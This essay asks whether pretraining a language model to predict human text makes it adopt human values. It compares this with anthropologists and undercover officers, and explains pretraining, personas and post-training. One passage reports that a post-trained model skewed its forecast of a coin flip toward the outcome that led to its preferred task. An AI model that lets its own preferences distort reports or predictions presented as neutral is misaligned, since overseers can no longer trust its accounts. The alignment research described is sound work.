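# Does predicting people for a long time make a learner share their values?

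## The question, and how a text predictor is trained

Anthropologists, undercover police officers and criminologists spend months or years learning how a particular group of people thinks, and some report coming to share the group's values. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, goes through something similar. Its developers first train it to predict human-written text, more of it than anyone could read in a lifetime. It is an open question whether this training alone shapes how the model tends to act, or only supplies knowledge of what people value, which later training then puts to use.

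An anthropologist has lived in a fishing village for two years. When a boat comes in with a poor catch and the owner keeps the best fish for his own family, she can nearly always predict which neighbours will call him greedy and which will let it pass. Has learning to predict their judgements also made her share their values?

She at least knows what the villagers value. She may also be able to act as they would, for example by dividing the catch so that nobody took her for a stranger. Neither ability shows how she divides things at home, where nobody has asked her to play a villager. If she does it the village way there too, she acts that way by default. Even then the habit may be shallow. If a sister called the custom unfair, she might give it up in an evening, or she might defend it, reason from it and keep to it even when that left her worse off. There are four different outcomes here: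 knowing what others value, being able to act as they would, acting that way by default, and holding to it under challenge. People often treat evidence for one as proof of another. A learner's default disposition is how it tends to act when nothing in the situation prompts it to play someone else. Internalisation is the degree to which a view that a learner can voice also governs its own reasoning and choices, including under challenge.

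Philosophers disagree about how much of a community's outlook an outsider must understand to predict its judgements. John McDowell, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out, held that an outsider cannot anticipate how a community will apply a value word to new cases without grasping the point of the evaluation. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who cannot even imagine holding the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" will find no neutral list of features that fits everything its users call lewd and nothing else. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka reply that such a word may combine a partial description with a plain judgement of good or bad, so the outsider mainly needs to learn which features the insiders think make a thing good. An atheist, for example, can know very well what believers will call blasphemous. Both accounts require the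 forecaster to understand what the insiders care about, but neither requires her to care about it herself.

### How pretraining works

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The network's weights, a large set of numbers, determine these probabilities. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are noise. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, makes the predictions good by repeating one small procedure.

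Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate it with the phrase "So long and thanks for all". Suppose the network has the first five words. In a simplified version with only four candidates for the sixth, it gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The true next word is "all". The network's error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that word:

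loss = −log p(true next token | all the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms the loss here is about 0.82. Had the text continued with "that", it would have been about 2.53. A probability of 1 for the true word gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes cost the most. The training program then works out, for each weight, which way a small change would reduce the loss, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. This is gradient descent. In practice the program averages the loss over a long run of T positions before each adjustment:

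average loss = (1/T) × the sum, over positions t = 1 to T, of −log p(token t+1 | tokens 1 to t)

At the next position, the program supplies the true word "all", whatever the network predicted, and the network predicts the word after it. Engineers call this teacher forcing. Nobody has to label anything, because the text contains the answers. The network's own guesses never become part of the text it predicts from.

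The training text comes mainly from the web, but also includes books, encyclopedias, academic papers, code and social media. Dolma, an open collection that Jurafsky and Martin describe, holds three trillion tokens, which would take a person roughly 17,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. People from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of such text, which matters for whose values a model might pick up.

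The network learns facts and attitudes in the same way, and the training loss does not distinguish between them. Jurafsky and Martin point out that it can learn arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is 2", and that from many sentences like "The professor said that he" it can learn to associate professors with men. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, claiming that the probability of each next token depends implicitly on the values that guided the writers, so what a model generates does not separate knowledge from values. That seems right about the text, but it shows less about the model's own values, since an accurate forecast of what a greedy man will say depends on his greed even if the forecaster is not greedy. Whether a predictor takes on the values it predicts in any stronger sense is disputed.

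### Base models, personas and the Assistant

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. To predict text about people, it has to track what they want and know. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives a story as an example. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been trying to get the same job for months, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To complete such a story plausibly, a base model has to represent both characters' aims and, to some extent, the implied author's.

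A persona is a character, with typical traits and aims, that a model can write as. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still be one persona, as long as their values stay the same. Inferring who is writing helps a model predict what comes next, which is a plausible reason for pretraining to produce personas.

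A base model has no usual persona. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives a small demonstration: ask one for the capital of France and it may continue with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as further questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. It answers if the prompt looks like a transcript in which an assistant is about to reply. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) puts the general point in terms of the training objective. With unlimited representative data and complete training, the model's probabilities would approach the actual distribution of human continuations in each context. An idealised way to write this is as a mixture:

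p(next text | context) = the sum, over personas, of p(persona | context) × p(next text | persona, context)

Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. They then use people's preferences between pairs of responses, or other rewards, to make better responses more likely. This training makes one persona, the Assistant, the model's usual one. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training mostly selects and refines a character from material the model already has from pretraining. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this framing as central to current work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on intended values. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. They consider its strictest form, in which post-training only shifts probability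 between existing hypotheses about who is speaking, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

The mixture formula shows where the four outcomes would appear in a language model. Knowing what a kind of person values belongs to the second factor, the prediction once the persona is fixed. Being able to act as that person takes little more, since a program can draw a token from the predicted probabilities, add it to the text and repeat. The two abilities therefore nearly coincide in a text predictor, whereas many human spectators can foresee a move they could never make. Imitation can still lag behind recognition, however. When Understanding AI gave a base model 143 words by one of its journalists, from an article newer than the model, the model identified him but then imitated him badly.

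The first factor determines a model's default disposition, which is the persona that gets the largest share when the context is neutral. Whether the model holds to a view under challenge depends partly on how much that share changes when a user argues, flatters or asks for a different persona. The share can change a good deal even in finished chatbots. Understanding AI describes how one flattering reply in a conversation makes the next more likely. An ideal base model could therefore know every outlook in its training text and act out any of them on request, but its default would be only the mixture of authors that the context suggested.

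### The analogy as an argument

Written out, the comparison with fieldworkers runs like this:

1. Modelling a group of people closely for a long time shifts human observers toward that group's values.
2. Pretraining consists of modelling people closely for a very long time.
3. So pretraining shifts language models toward the values of the people whose text they predict.

The first premise is a factual claim about human beings, and anthropologists' reports about themselves after long fieldwork are only part of the evidence for it. Besides modeling their hosts, fieldworkers eat with them, depend on them and befriend them, and any of this could produce a change that looks like an effect of understanding.

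The second premise holds in the sense that the story of Linda and David illustrates. But the anthropologist studied one village, while pretraining uses text from millions of writers who contradict each other, so the model has no single group to move toward. The model also takes no part in what it reads. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) stresses that during pretraining a model "observes from the outside" and that nothing in the process encourages a single "I" to form. The conclusion follows from the premises only if modelling others is itself what shifts people's values, through a mechanism that also operates in a network trained by gradient descent.

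It is also unclear what in a language model corresponds to the anthropologist. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute values to the network but sensible to attribute them to the characters it produces, including the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the same theory, compares this to discussing Hamlet's psychology. If this is right, the conclusion should be about the Assistant, and learning to predict people would most likely affect its values through the material it is built from. Minder and colleagues describe the Assistant as assembled from fragments of many speakers' personas, with whatever values those fragments carry. Pretraining could then shape the Assistant's default values even if the base model never preferred one author to another.

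### Forming values and converting them

The main difficulty with the analogy is that the anthropologist arrived in the village as an adult, with views about fairness that two years among the villagers could change, whereas a network starts from random weights and has no views. If pretraining affects a network's values, it does so by forming them rather than by changing existing ones.

Pretraining leaves a network very little time to acquire dispositions unlike those in human text, which that text could then displace. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and that researchers can strengthen to make the trait appear in the output. In OLMo-3, an open model, such directions were present within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and they remained largely effective for steering the model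 after post-training. The study covered four traits, and a usable direction shows only that the network can represent and express a trait, not that it does so by default.

Forming may also be the stronger process. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections, which another model had written to fit a chosen set of values, into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. They trained one model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only at the end, in midtraining, a stage of further training on chosen documents before post-training. Both models then went through identical post-training. The model with early exposure followed the chosen values more closely and took the risky option less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. Late exposure brought no improvement on the dilemmas. The gap between early and late exposure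 was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 19 points for a model with 3 billion weights trained on five times as much text. Late exposure was enough, however, to make a model resist users' attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers.

These reflections stated values outright, in the voice the Assistant would later use, so the experiment differs considerably from ordinary prediction of other people. Still, if timing matters this much, fieldworkers are weak evidence about pretraining. Pretraining could form values even if anthropologists almost never convert, and if they often do, the mechanism might need an existing self. Aydin and colleagues prefer to compare a model with a child, whose starting point is more similar, although a child takes part in family life from the beginning. Fieldwork is closer to experiments that train an existing model further, because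 in both cases the learner is already formed when the exposure begins.

### Reading one's own values into others

An observer can also seem to have adopted a group's values when her own haven't changed. Suppose the anthropologist cared about equal shares before she saw the village, and she thinks the villagers' quarrels over fish are about equality when they are really about rank. She will think their values resemble hers, and she may sincerely report that she has come to share them.

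Marks and colleagues found something like this in a language model. In their test passage, a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, for instance a harmless problem about dice if it lands heads and a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The passage stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. Claude Sonnet 4.5, after post-training, wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and the sides of the coin swapped, it gave substantially higher probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task. Its base model typically gave each outcome a probability near 50%.

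In this test, the preferences came with post-training and influenced a forecast about an event that they could not affect. A close match between a chatbot's own answers and its predictions of people's answers is therefore weak evidence that it has absorbed their values, because its own preferences may have shaped the predictions. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what the people actually chose and what the learner chose before it began to study them.

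## What anthropologists report about themselves after long fieldwork

Anthropologists learn about a people mainly through participant observation, which means living among them for a long time and joining in what they do. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes the method's sole purpose as understanding local knowledge, values and practices from the native's point of view. Bronisław Malinowski, who worked in the Trobriand Islands off New Guinea during the First World War, did the most to make this the standard method. According to *Traditional Ethnographic Approaches*, a ROTEL textbook chapter, earlier anthropologists had worked through translators, but Malinowski learned the language and took part in daily life.

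Two fieldworkers who both report years of participant observation may have taken part to very different degrees. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, a British anthropologist who studied several peoples of the southern Sudan, recalls in *Some Reminiscences and Reflections on Fieldwork* that he had a hut and cattle byre like his neighbours', hunted with spear and bow, learned to make pots and consulted oracles. He admits to "a certain pretence" in this. The French anthropologist Jeanne Favret-Saada (2012), in *Being affected*, is more critical of the method. She found that colleagues who wrote about witchcraft mostly questioned paid informants and attended events, which is the minimum needed to observe them.

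### "Going native"

Colonial Europeans used "gone native", usually as a reproach, for a European who took up the dress, household or religion of the people they ruled. Anthropologists later borrowed the phrase for a fieldworker who takes on the outlook of the group observed. The phrase implies that European ways are normal and that any departure from them is a lapse. It also implies that each people has a single outlook to adopt, although Evans-Pritchard found that his hosts disagreed with one another as much as Europeans do.

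Pels and Salemink (1994), in *Five Theses on Ethnography as Colonial Practice*, treat the writing of ethnography as itself part of colonial rule. Evans-Pritchard's work among the Azande of central Africa is an example. In her introduction to *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (2005), the Brazilian edition of his best-known book, Eva Gillies explains that the Anglo-Egyptian government of the Sudan had commissioned him to make an ethnographic survey. The same government had moved scattered Azande families into large settlements along its new roads to control sleeping sickness, and he did much of his research there. Even if he came to share Azande values, his position differed from theirs because he was working for the government that ruled them.

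The encyclopedia entry *Going Native* describes a different use of the phrase, for white North Americans who "played Indian" in fraternal orders, at summer camps and in the 1960s counterculture. They imitated an invented Indian, close to nature and free of modern life, who suited their own needs and had little connection to any real people. A fieldworker who attributes her own values to her hosts makes a subtler version of this mistake.

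### Living by other people's rules

In 1879 the Smithsonian Institution sent Frank Hamilton Cushing, then 22, to Zuni Pueblo in New Mexico. He was supposed to stay a few months but remained for about four and a half years. His own account, *My Adventures in Zuñi*, first ran as a magazine series in 1882–83, according to The Online Books Page. In it, the governor of the pueblo replaces Cushing's clothes and bedding with Zuni ones and makes him eat Zuni food. The Zuni eventually initiated him into the highest levels of their religion, according to Sacred Texts, and he began signing himself as both a Zuni war chief and a government ethnologist.

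Cushing also took the pueblo's side against a land claim by relatives of a United States senator, and the quarrel contributed to his recall in 1884. This is better evidence that he had internalised Zuni values than the costume or the title, because he lost something by it. But he remained an ethnologist, and in publishing his findings he followed his employer's values over the priests'. His government reports included Zuni creation myths and accounts of ritual objects, some of which the priests did not mean for outsiders.

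Evans-Pritchard left a fuller record of his own thinking. He spent twenty months among the Azande, spread over 1926 to 1930 according to Wheater. The Azande blamed most misfortunes on witchcraft and settled difficult questions with a poison oracle. The operator forced a strychnine-like poison into a chicken's beak and asked the oracle a question, and the answer depended on whether the bird died. Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison for his household and neighbours and followed the verdicts. In a 1937 passage that Dennis and Rooke quote in *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion*, he calls this "as satisfactory a way of running my home and affairs as any other" he knew.

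In *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, a chapter of the same book, Evans-Pritchard also writes that he learned the idiom of Zande thought and came to apply notions of witchcraft as spontaneously as the Azande did. Yet the chapter begins by stating that witches, as the Azande conceive them, clearly cannot exist, and he says he always argued with his hosts. When a boy blamed witchcraft for a festering cut on his toe, Evans-Pritchard told him that he had been careless and that the tree stump he had kicked had grown there naturally. The boy agreed that the stump had grown naturally, but asked why he had hit this one when he was watching the path as he always did, and why this cut had not healed like his others.

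One night Evans-Pritchard saw a moving light that he could not trace, and his neighbours told him it was witchcraft. An old man in a nearby homestead died the next morning. Strange History's *Evans-Pritchard and the Witch* (2017) quotes him writing first that the death "fully explained" the light, as any Zande would have said, and then that the light was possibly a handful of burning grass someone had carried to see by. He could give either explanation and knew which one he would defend to his colleagues.

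His later essay suggests how this happened. He could hardly hold a conversation unless he took witchcraft for granted, and nobody would hunt or travel with him until the oracle had declared the trip safe. He writes that someone who must act as though he believed "ends in believing, or half-believing, as one acts". He adds that he accepted these ideas while living among the Azande, but rejected them in his own culture and still did. His default therefore depended on where he was. In the first section's example, that would mean dividing the fish the village way only while in the village.

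He describes one change that does seem to have lasted after he returned home, and it has little to do with witchcraft. He writes that he learned something more of courage, endurance, patience, resignation and forbearance from Africans, and that the Nuer, cattle herders he lived with after the Azande, taught him more about the nature of God than he had ever learned at home. These are values, or close to them. They were also close to what he already held, since he remarks that God and the soul were familiar ideas to a European, whereas witchcraft was not. Perhaps observers take on an outlook more easily when they already half share it, though this is one man's recollection, decades later.

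### Changed without understanding, and converted

In Favret-Saada's case, being changed by a group was distinct from being able to model it, though the analogy with text predictors conflates the two. She worked from 1969 to 1972 in the Bocage, a farming region of north-western France, where families who suffered repeated misfortunes suspected a neighbour of bewitching them and hired a "dewitcher" to fight back. They would not discuss this with an ethnographer, and began to talk to her only when her uncontrollable reactions convinced them that witchcraft had caught her too. Some thought she was bewitched, and others thought she was a dewitcher who could help them. After eighteen months she made an appointment for herself with a dewitcher called Madame Flora.

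She attended about two hundred séances. In some, the dewitcher examined her private life and ordered her to change it. She suffered panic, blurred vision and near-hallucinations. Yet she writes that, from the first séance to the last, she understood practically nothing of what was happening. She came to understand it about ten years later, when she and her colleague Josée Contreras analysed her recordings of some thirty sessions. She never believed, as a proposition, that a witch could harm her with spells, and she doubts that the peasants did either. She also denies that being affected means identifying with the local point of view. Her account counts against the idea that modelling people is what changes an observer. She was deeply affected by having a place in the system, where neighbours and a healer treated her as one of the afflicted, while her model of it was still poor.

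Others did not accept that Favret-Saada had only visited this world. She recounts in *Death at your heels* (2012) that many people asked for her help after her first book on the subject appeared in 1977.

The American sociologist Bennetta Jules-Rosette went further than any of these fieldworkers. Over several stays beginning in 1969, she studied the Apostolic Church of John Maranke, an independent African church with congregations in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo and neighbouring countries. She started as an observer, then was baptised and became a member. In *African Apostles* (1975) she describes conversion as a shock, a clash between two realms of thought and action, after which she could no longer describe the rituals as she had before. She kept her academic career and wrote for other scholars. She presented her membership as a source of knowledge about the church, though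 many colleagues would have seen it as a failure of method.

Of these cases, hers is the clearest example of someone adopting a view and then living by it, and it is also the one in which the group most wanted that result. The Apostles preach and baptise to make members, and they had words, songs and a ceremony ready for her conversion. Azande households had no interest in converting Evans-Pritchard and only needed him to behave sensibly before a hunt.

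### Interpretive drift

Tanya Luhrmann, an American anthropologist, gives the most detailed account of how such a change happens. For her doctoral research in the early 1980s, she studied educated, middle-class Londoners who practised ritual magic. International Times' *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft by Tania Lurhmann*, a review of the resulting book, reports that she spent almost every night of fourteen months with them, taking part in rituals and giving tarot readings. According to Kirkus Reviews, she joined a witchcraft coven and the Hornsey Group, a fraternity devoted to meditation and the "Western Mysteries". In the University of Cambridge's *Tanya Luhrmann*, a recorded interview, she says she had been her school's "famous atheist".

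Luhrmann's *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* set out to explain how once-sceptical people become committed to magic, according to the Stanford Department of Anthropology's page on the book. Few of them had been persuaded by argument. She calls the change they went through interpretive drift, a slow and often unnoticed shift in how someone interprets events as they become involved in an activity. Suppose a computer programmer joins a group out of curiosity and takes part in a ritual devoted to water.

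1. Practice changes what she notices. She has learned a new set of categories, from tarot cards, astrology and the four elements, and she starts to see instances. That week a pipe bursts at work and a friend cries on the telephone. Without the ritual she would not have connected the two.
2. The new pattern then changes what she counts as evidence. The group discusses each ritual afterwards and treats such events as results. Since nobody said in advance what the ritual should cause, many events can confirm it and hardly any can refute it. Meditation and visualisation add evidence of another kind, because she begins to have vivid images, striking dreams and a feeling of power during rituals, and these seem to her like contact with something.
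3. Belief comes last, largely as an explanation of what she is already doing. When a sceptical friend asks whether magic works, she needs an answer, and the group has several. Magic is a real force that science has not yet found, or it is true in its own separate realm, or it is a set of symbols that works on the mind.

Luhrmann found that magicians moved between these defences, and the same person could make a strong claim in one conversation and a much weaker one in another. Their stated belief was rather shallow, judged by whether they held to it under challenge. Their habits of noticing went deeper, and an argument about whether magic is real would hardly change them.

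Luhrmann took up the same practice as the magicians she studied and had many of the same experiences. She has described reading a book on magic on a train, feeling power run through her, and then finding that a bicycle light in her bag had begun to melt. One morning, well into her fieldwork, she woke and saw six druids beckoning to her from the window. They vanished when she jumped out of bed. But she did not become a magician. She explains in her book that she had a strong reason not to agree that rituals changed the physical world, because doing so would have undermined the observer's account she was there to write.

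Her later work provides better evidence than memoir for one part of the mechanism. ALIUS's *The anthropology of mind*, an interview with her, cites a 2013 study by Luhrmann, Nusbaum and Thisted in which prayer practice made people's mental images more vivid and led to more reports of unusual sensory experiences. The researchers randomly assigned Christians to imaginative prayer or to lectures on the Gospels, so the difference did not come from who chose to pray. But everyone in both groups already believed, and the study provides little evidence about whether practice creates belief in people who lack it. The London research has a similar gap, because its subjects had all sought out magic, and people who tried one ritual and found it silly were unlikely to be included.

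"My fieldwork was not about belief. It was about experience," Luhrmann told the religion site The Immanent Frame. The magicians she studied had insisted that anyone who wanted to understand magic would have to practise it. If they were right, a reader of their books could pick up the categories from the first step but would lack most of the second. This limits what we can infer from drift about a text predictor. Pretraining gives the predictor plenty of a group's categories and even its excuses, but the predictor never performs a ritual itself and then waits a week to see what it has done.

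### Understanding without sympathy

Malinowski spent about two years in the Trobriand Islands, over two stays. He wrote in 1922 that the ethnographer's goal was to grasp the native's point of view and to realise "his vision of his world", and his books on the islanders persuaded generations of readers that he had done it. In 1967, twenty-five years after his death, his widow published the private diary he had kept in the field. It is full of boredom, lust, worries about his health and contempt for the people he was studying. In late 1917, during his second stay, he wrote that their life seemed to him without interest or importance, as remote from him as the life of a dog, and some other entries are harsher.

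Malinowski's diary embarrassed anthropologists because many of them had supposed that a gift for sympathy explained his success. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz drew on the diary in a 1974 essay, *From the Native's Point of View*, to argue that fieldworkers work out the concepts their informants perceive with, but do not perceive what their informants perceive. He thought this was more like getting a joke or catching an allusion than like communion, and a person can get a joke without liking whoever told it.

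Favret-Saada, whose own field journal left out private feelings, describes Malinowski's diary as the place where he could let himself go after hours of putting on a brave face. Because he used it to vent, the diary is more hostile than he was on an average day. Even so, it makes it hard to believe that modelling people closely reliably leads someone to share their values. At most, Malinowski came to share some of their values in ways the diary doesn't show.

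Kathleen Blee, an American sociologist, found the views of the people she studied for *Inside Organized Racism* (2002) abhorrent. She read a year's output of publications from racist groups across the United States, then took the life histories of 34 women active in them. She told the women that she did not share their convictions, and she reports feeling mostly fear. She was able to explain in detail how ordinary women learned racist views from these groups, which many had joined without holding strong racist views. Her work shows no sign that she came to share those views.

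Her year of reading resembles pretraining more than anything Cushing did, and it left her opposed to what she had read. But she arrived with firm convictions and spent only hours with each woman, while Luhrmann spent more than a year of evenings with the magicians. The interviews also kept reminding her that she opposed the group. The women came to share the group's values after joining it, through friends and activities, which fits the other half of the pattern.

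### Rapport and roles

Sociologists turned "going native" into a warning about method in the 1950s. S. M. Miller described a milder problem in *The Participant Observer and "Over-Rapport"* (1952), about his research on the leaders of a local trade union. As they became his friends, he could no longer ask them certain hard questions without damaging the friendship, so he dropped those lines of inquiry. He also came to see the union more from the leaders' side than the ordinary members'. Over-rapport can make a study read as though its author had adopted the group's values when he was only being tactful.

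Raymond Gold's *Roles in Sociological Field Observations* (1958) classifies fieldworkers by how much they participate. A complete participant joins the group and hides the research. A participant-as-observer also joins in, but the group knows about the research; most anthropologists work this way. An observer-as-participant makes brief contact, often a single interview, and a complete observer watches without interacting. Gold thought the danger of going native was greatest in the two most participatory roles. A complete participant may come to express himself through the role so fully that he can hardly report his findings. The complete observer runs the opposite risk of judging everything by his own culture's standards, because nobody corrects him.

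A model in pretraining is a complete observer under this scheme, the role in which Gold expected the least conversion. But he was generalising from the experience of field researchers, who all already had a culture of their own.

### What a collection of cases can establish

Nobody knows how many anthropologists have spent years with a people and come home with their own values unchanged, and those who have seldom write about it. Those who changed completely may also be missing from the published record, if they left the profession and stopped publishing. Any rate of "going native" inferred from famous examples is therefore a guess that could be too high or too low.

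Fieldworkers are also unrepresentative in other ways. They choose where to go, sometimes because a way of life already attracts them, and their hosts choose whom to let in. *Becoming an 'Inside-Outsider'*, a first-person essay on long immersion among the Kongo of central Africa, reports that the immersion considerably altered its author's earlier observations. It also says that such work requires considerable personal commitment and, ideally, an existing network willing to take the researcher in. People who meet those conditions are probably easier to change than most. Evans-Pritchard is a partial exception, since he had no interest in witchcraft before he met the Azande and took it up because they talked about it daily.

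The reports also depend on how well anthropologists know themselves. Evans-Pritchard suspected that the people an anthropologist studies can change him in subtle ways, possibly without his knowing it. In the same essay, he insisted that a fieldworker always remains inwardly a member of his own society. Both may be true, but if fieldwork can change people without their knowing it, his assurance that they remain members of their own society is weaker evidence. A friend who had watched him make decisions before and after his time in Africa would have been better placed to judge whether he had changed.

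None of these cases separates prediction from friendship, dependence and taking part, which is the biggest problem with comparing them to language models. Evans-Pritchard thought that only the need for close company and friendship can force a man to make the required "transference" to another way of life. He therefore doubted that it helped an anthropologist to bring his wife along, because a couple form a small closed community. Without his hosts' company, he wrote, he would have sunk into "disorientated craziness". On this view, loneliness causes much of the change in an anthropologist, and a network that predicts text has nothing like loneliness.

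Most of these cases also concern beliefs about how the world works, such as whether witches cause misfortune, rather than views about what is good or fair. Evans-Pritchard could use an oracle to run his household for months without changing his views on courage or greed. His remarks on patience and forbearance, and Cushing's defense of Zuni land, are closer to the change in values that the analogy requires.

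## Undercover officers, researchers of crime, and theories of how criminal values are learned

An undercover police officer has to model a group as closely as an anthropologist does, and can be beaten or killed for a mistake. But the officer starts out opposed to the group, and they disagree about right and wrong, such as whether it is acceptable to sell heroin. Evans-Pritchard and the Azande disagreed mostly about what causes misfortune. Police disciplinary files and records of court convictions also provide some evidence that doesn't depend on what officers say about themselves.

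Reports on undercover officers often use "going native" for several different changes. Suppose an officer spends a year posing as a buyer for a ring of car thieves. He may come to sympathize with the thieves and feel bad about arresting them. He may go on swearing and sitting with his back to the wall at home, out of habit. Stress may make him sleep badly and drink, and if he is corrupt, he may pocket some of the money from the deals. None of this requires him to think that stealing cars is all right. If he came to think so, and judged new cases accordingly, he would have adopted the thieves' values. The analogy with language models depends on such a change.

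### Who took part in the studies

Mark Pogrebin and Eric Poole (1993) interviewed 40 current and former undercover officers from three federal agencies and eight city police departments around Denver. They asked about informants and suspects, family life and the return to ordinary duty. George Miller's 1987 study in the journal *Criminology* used 18 interviews with undercover officers and their supervisors. *Breaking the Law to Enforce It* (Joh 2009), a law review article on police who take part in crimes, reports that eight of those officers had worked in deep cover after less than a day of training.

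The psychologist Michel Girodo used questionnaires. For one survey, he approached 350 federal agents at random and 271 agreed to take part, according to *Recent Developments In Undercover Policing* (Marx, 1995). Gary Marx, a sociologist, had already written the standard history, *Undercover* (1988), using unpublished documents and interviews with the FBI and local police. The most detailed recent interviews are in *An Exploration of Well-being in Former Covert and Undercover Police Officers* (Curran, 2020). Curran talked to three men and two women, whom he found through personal contacts and an organisation linked to the police.

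These samples are small and mostly made up of volunteers. *Mental Health Issues in Undercover Police Officers* (Moretti, Cavagnis and colleagues, 2025) searched four databases and found only six usable studies among 365 records. Those six measured problems such as distress, drinking and family trouble. None compared officers' views of crime before and after an assignment, which would be needed to detect adopted values. The evidence on values therefore comes from remarks in interviews and from single cases.

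### Sympathy for the people they deceived

Days before the trial of a major criminal he had helped to catch, an undercover officer asked whether he could be a character witness for the defence. He had come to know the man and felt for his family. He had still gathered the evidence, and he did not ask anyone to drop the charges.

This combination is common. Librett (2010), in *Becoming an Undercover*, describes two years he spent with a narcotics unit while working as a police supervisor elsewhere. An officer he calls Hector said of crack users he had spent time with, "They were my friends!" and added that they weren't bad people, apart from smoking crack. Hector was explaining how a recruit should learn to get inside the world of the people he would be buying from, so he also treated sympathy as part of the technique.

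Librett had worked undercover himself. He felt regret, affinity and a sense of betrayal when the police arrested dealers he had known for a long time, who were usually white, as he was. He describes no such feelings about the Black and Caribbean street dealers he arrested after brief purchases. He had spent more time with the first group and also resembled them more, so we can't tell from his account whether the time or the resemblance mattered.

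The officers Curran interviewed felt guilty mainly about targets who were parents or drug users, and much less about those who used extreme violence. They seem to have judged the people they deceived by ordinary moral standards they already held. If they had adopted the outlook of a violent gang, a member's violence should not have reduced their sympathy for him.

### A false identity that comes back

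Undercover officers rehearse a character until they can produce it without thinking, and sometimes it appears when they don't want it to. *Dissociative-type identity disturbances in undercover agents* (Girodo, Deck and Morrison, 2002) tested this in training, where there were no real criminals to befriend. The study followed 48 federal officers through three weeks of field exercises. Half trained as operators, who actively played a false identity, and half as coverpersons, who concealed their own identity more passively. One class used hypnosis to picture another self, and the other used imagination exercises.

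Some officers reported that the false identity had come back outside the exercises, and colleagues noticed it too. It happened more to officers who scored high on a questionnaire about dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings) and to those who had changed their appearance. Observers also saw it more often in officers who used imagination exercises to build the character. The operators, who had the more active role, reported no more of these episodes than the coverpersons.

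Rehearsing a role can produce something like a change of character within weeks, even without a criminal group to learn from. This is relevant to language models, which can write as many different personas and sometimes do so at the wrong moment. But the officers had made up the identity that returned. Its reappearance shows that a practised role can intrude on ordinary behaviour, but gives little evidence of whether the officer would defend what the character stands for.

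Two of Curran's officers reacted very differently to undercover work. One woman could leave her character at work, saying "that's Lucy, that's not me", and she assigned the fear and worry to Lucy too. One of the men based his character on a bully he had known, exercised excessively to look filthy and worn, and came to believe that he was a drug addict, even at home. Police officers who took him for an addict confronted him aggressively in the street, and he became afraid of the police. "And now I don't know who I am", he told Curran, who considers his case the closest of the five to going native. He describes confusion and shame about being an addict, but does not say that he came to approve of how addicts or dealers live. Being treated as an addict by people who believed he was one probably did more to fix the identity than his skill in predicting addicts.

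Learning a part from recordings and magazines can also leave gaps. Eddie, the recruit in Librett's narcotics unit, had to watch a music channel, memorize rap lyrics and read fan magazines as "homework". Within two weeks he had the right jacket and bandana, but for some weeks longer he kept wearing nearly new running shoes, which marked him as a policeman to his colleagues.

### Stress, drinking and theft

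Most of the systematic research on undercover officers concerns stress. G. M. Farkas studied 82 current and former undercover officers in Honolulu in 1986. Moretti and colleagues report that slightly more than half developed psychological problems during the assignment, on average about five months in. Excessive suspicion affected 44% during the work and about 20% afterwards, and alcohol abuse fell from about 20% to 12.5%. A later study by Love, Vinson and Kaufmann instead found the most symptoms among former undercover officers, fewer among officers who had never worked undercover, and the fewest among those still doing the work.

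Neither pattern is evidence of changed values. An officer can be frightened because he rejects the group's values and expects its members to kill him. Social Science Space's *Undercover pressures* (2013) describes a British officer, known as Lizzie James, who pretended for months to be attracted to Colin Stagg, an innocent man suspected of murder, in the hope that he would confess. She later received a six-figure sum for the trauma.

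Corruption seems closer to adopting criminal values, since a corrupt officer does what criminals do. In Girodo (1991), *Drug Corruption in Undercover Agents*, agents with more undercover experience reported more drug and alcohol abuse and more disciplinary offences. The link depended on personality, with greater risk for agents who had poor impulse control, neuroticism or a taste for new sensations, and less for those who saw themselves as disciplined. Girodo concluded that some traits lead to misconduct only in surroundings that encourage it. If he is right, the work gave these agents opportunities to act on tendencies they already had. Agents who like risk may also have sought out more undercover work, and a survey taken at one time cannot rule that out.

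In a comparison rare in this field, Farkas matched former undercover officers with other officers and found no significant difference in their disciplinary records. These records omit undiscovered misconduct, but that applies to both groups. The study is the best available evidence that long undercover work does not usually leave police officers more inclined to break rules. However, it covers only one city, and its sample might not include former undercover officers who had already left the force in disgrace.

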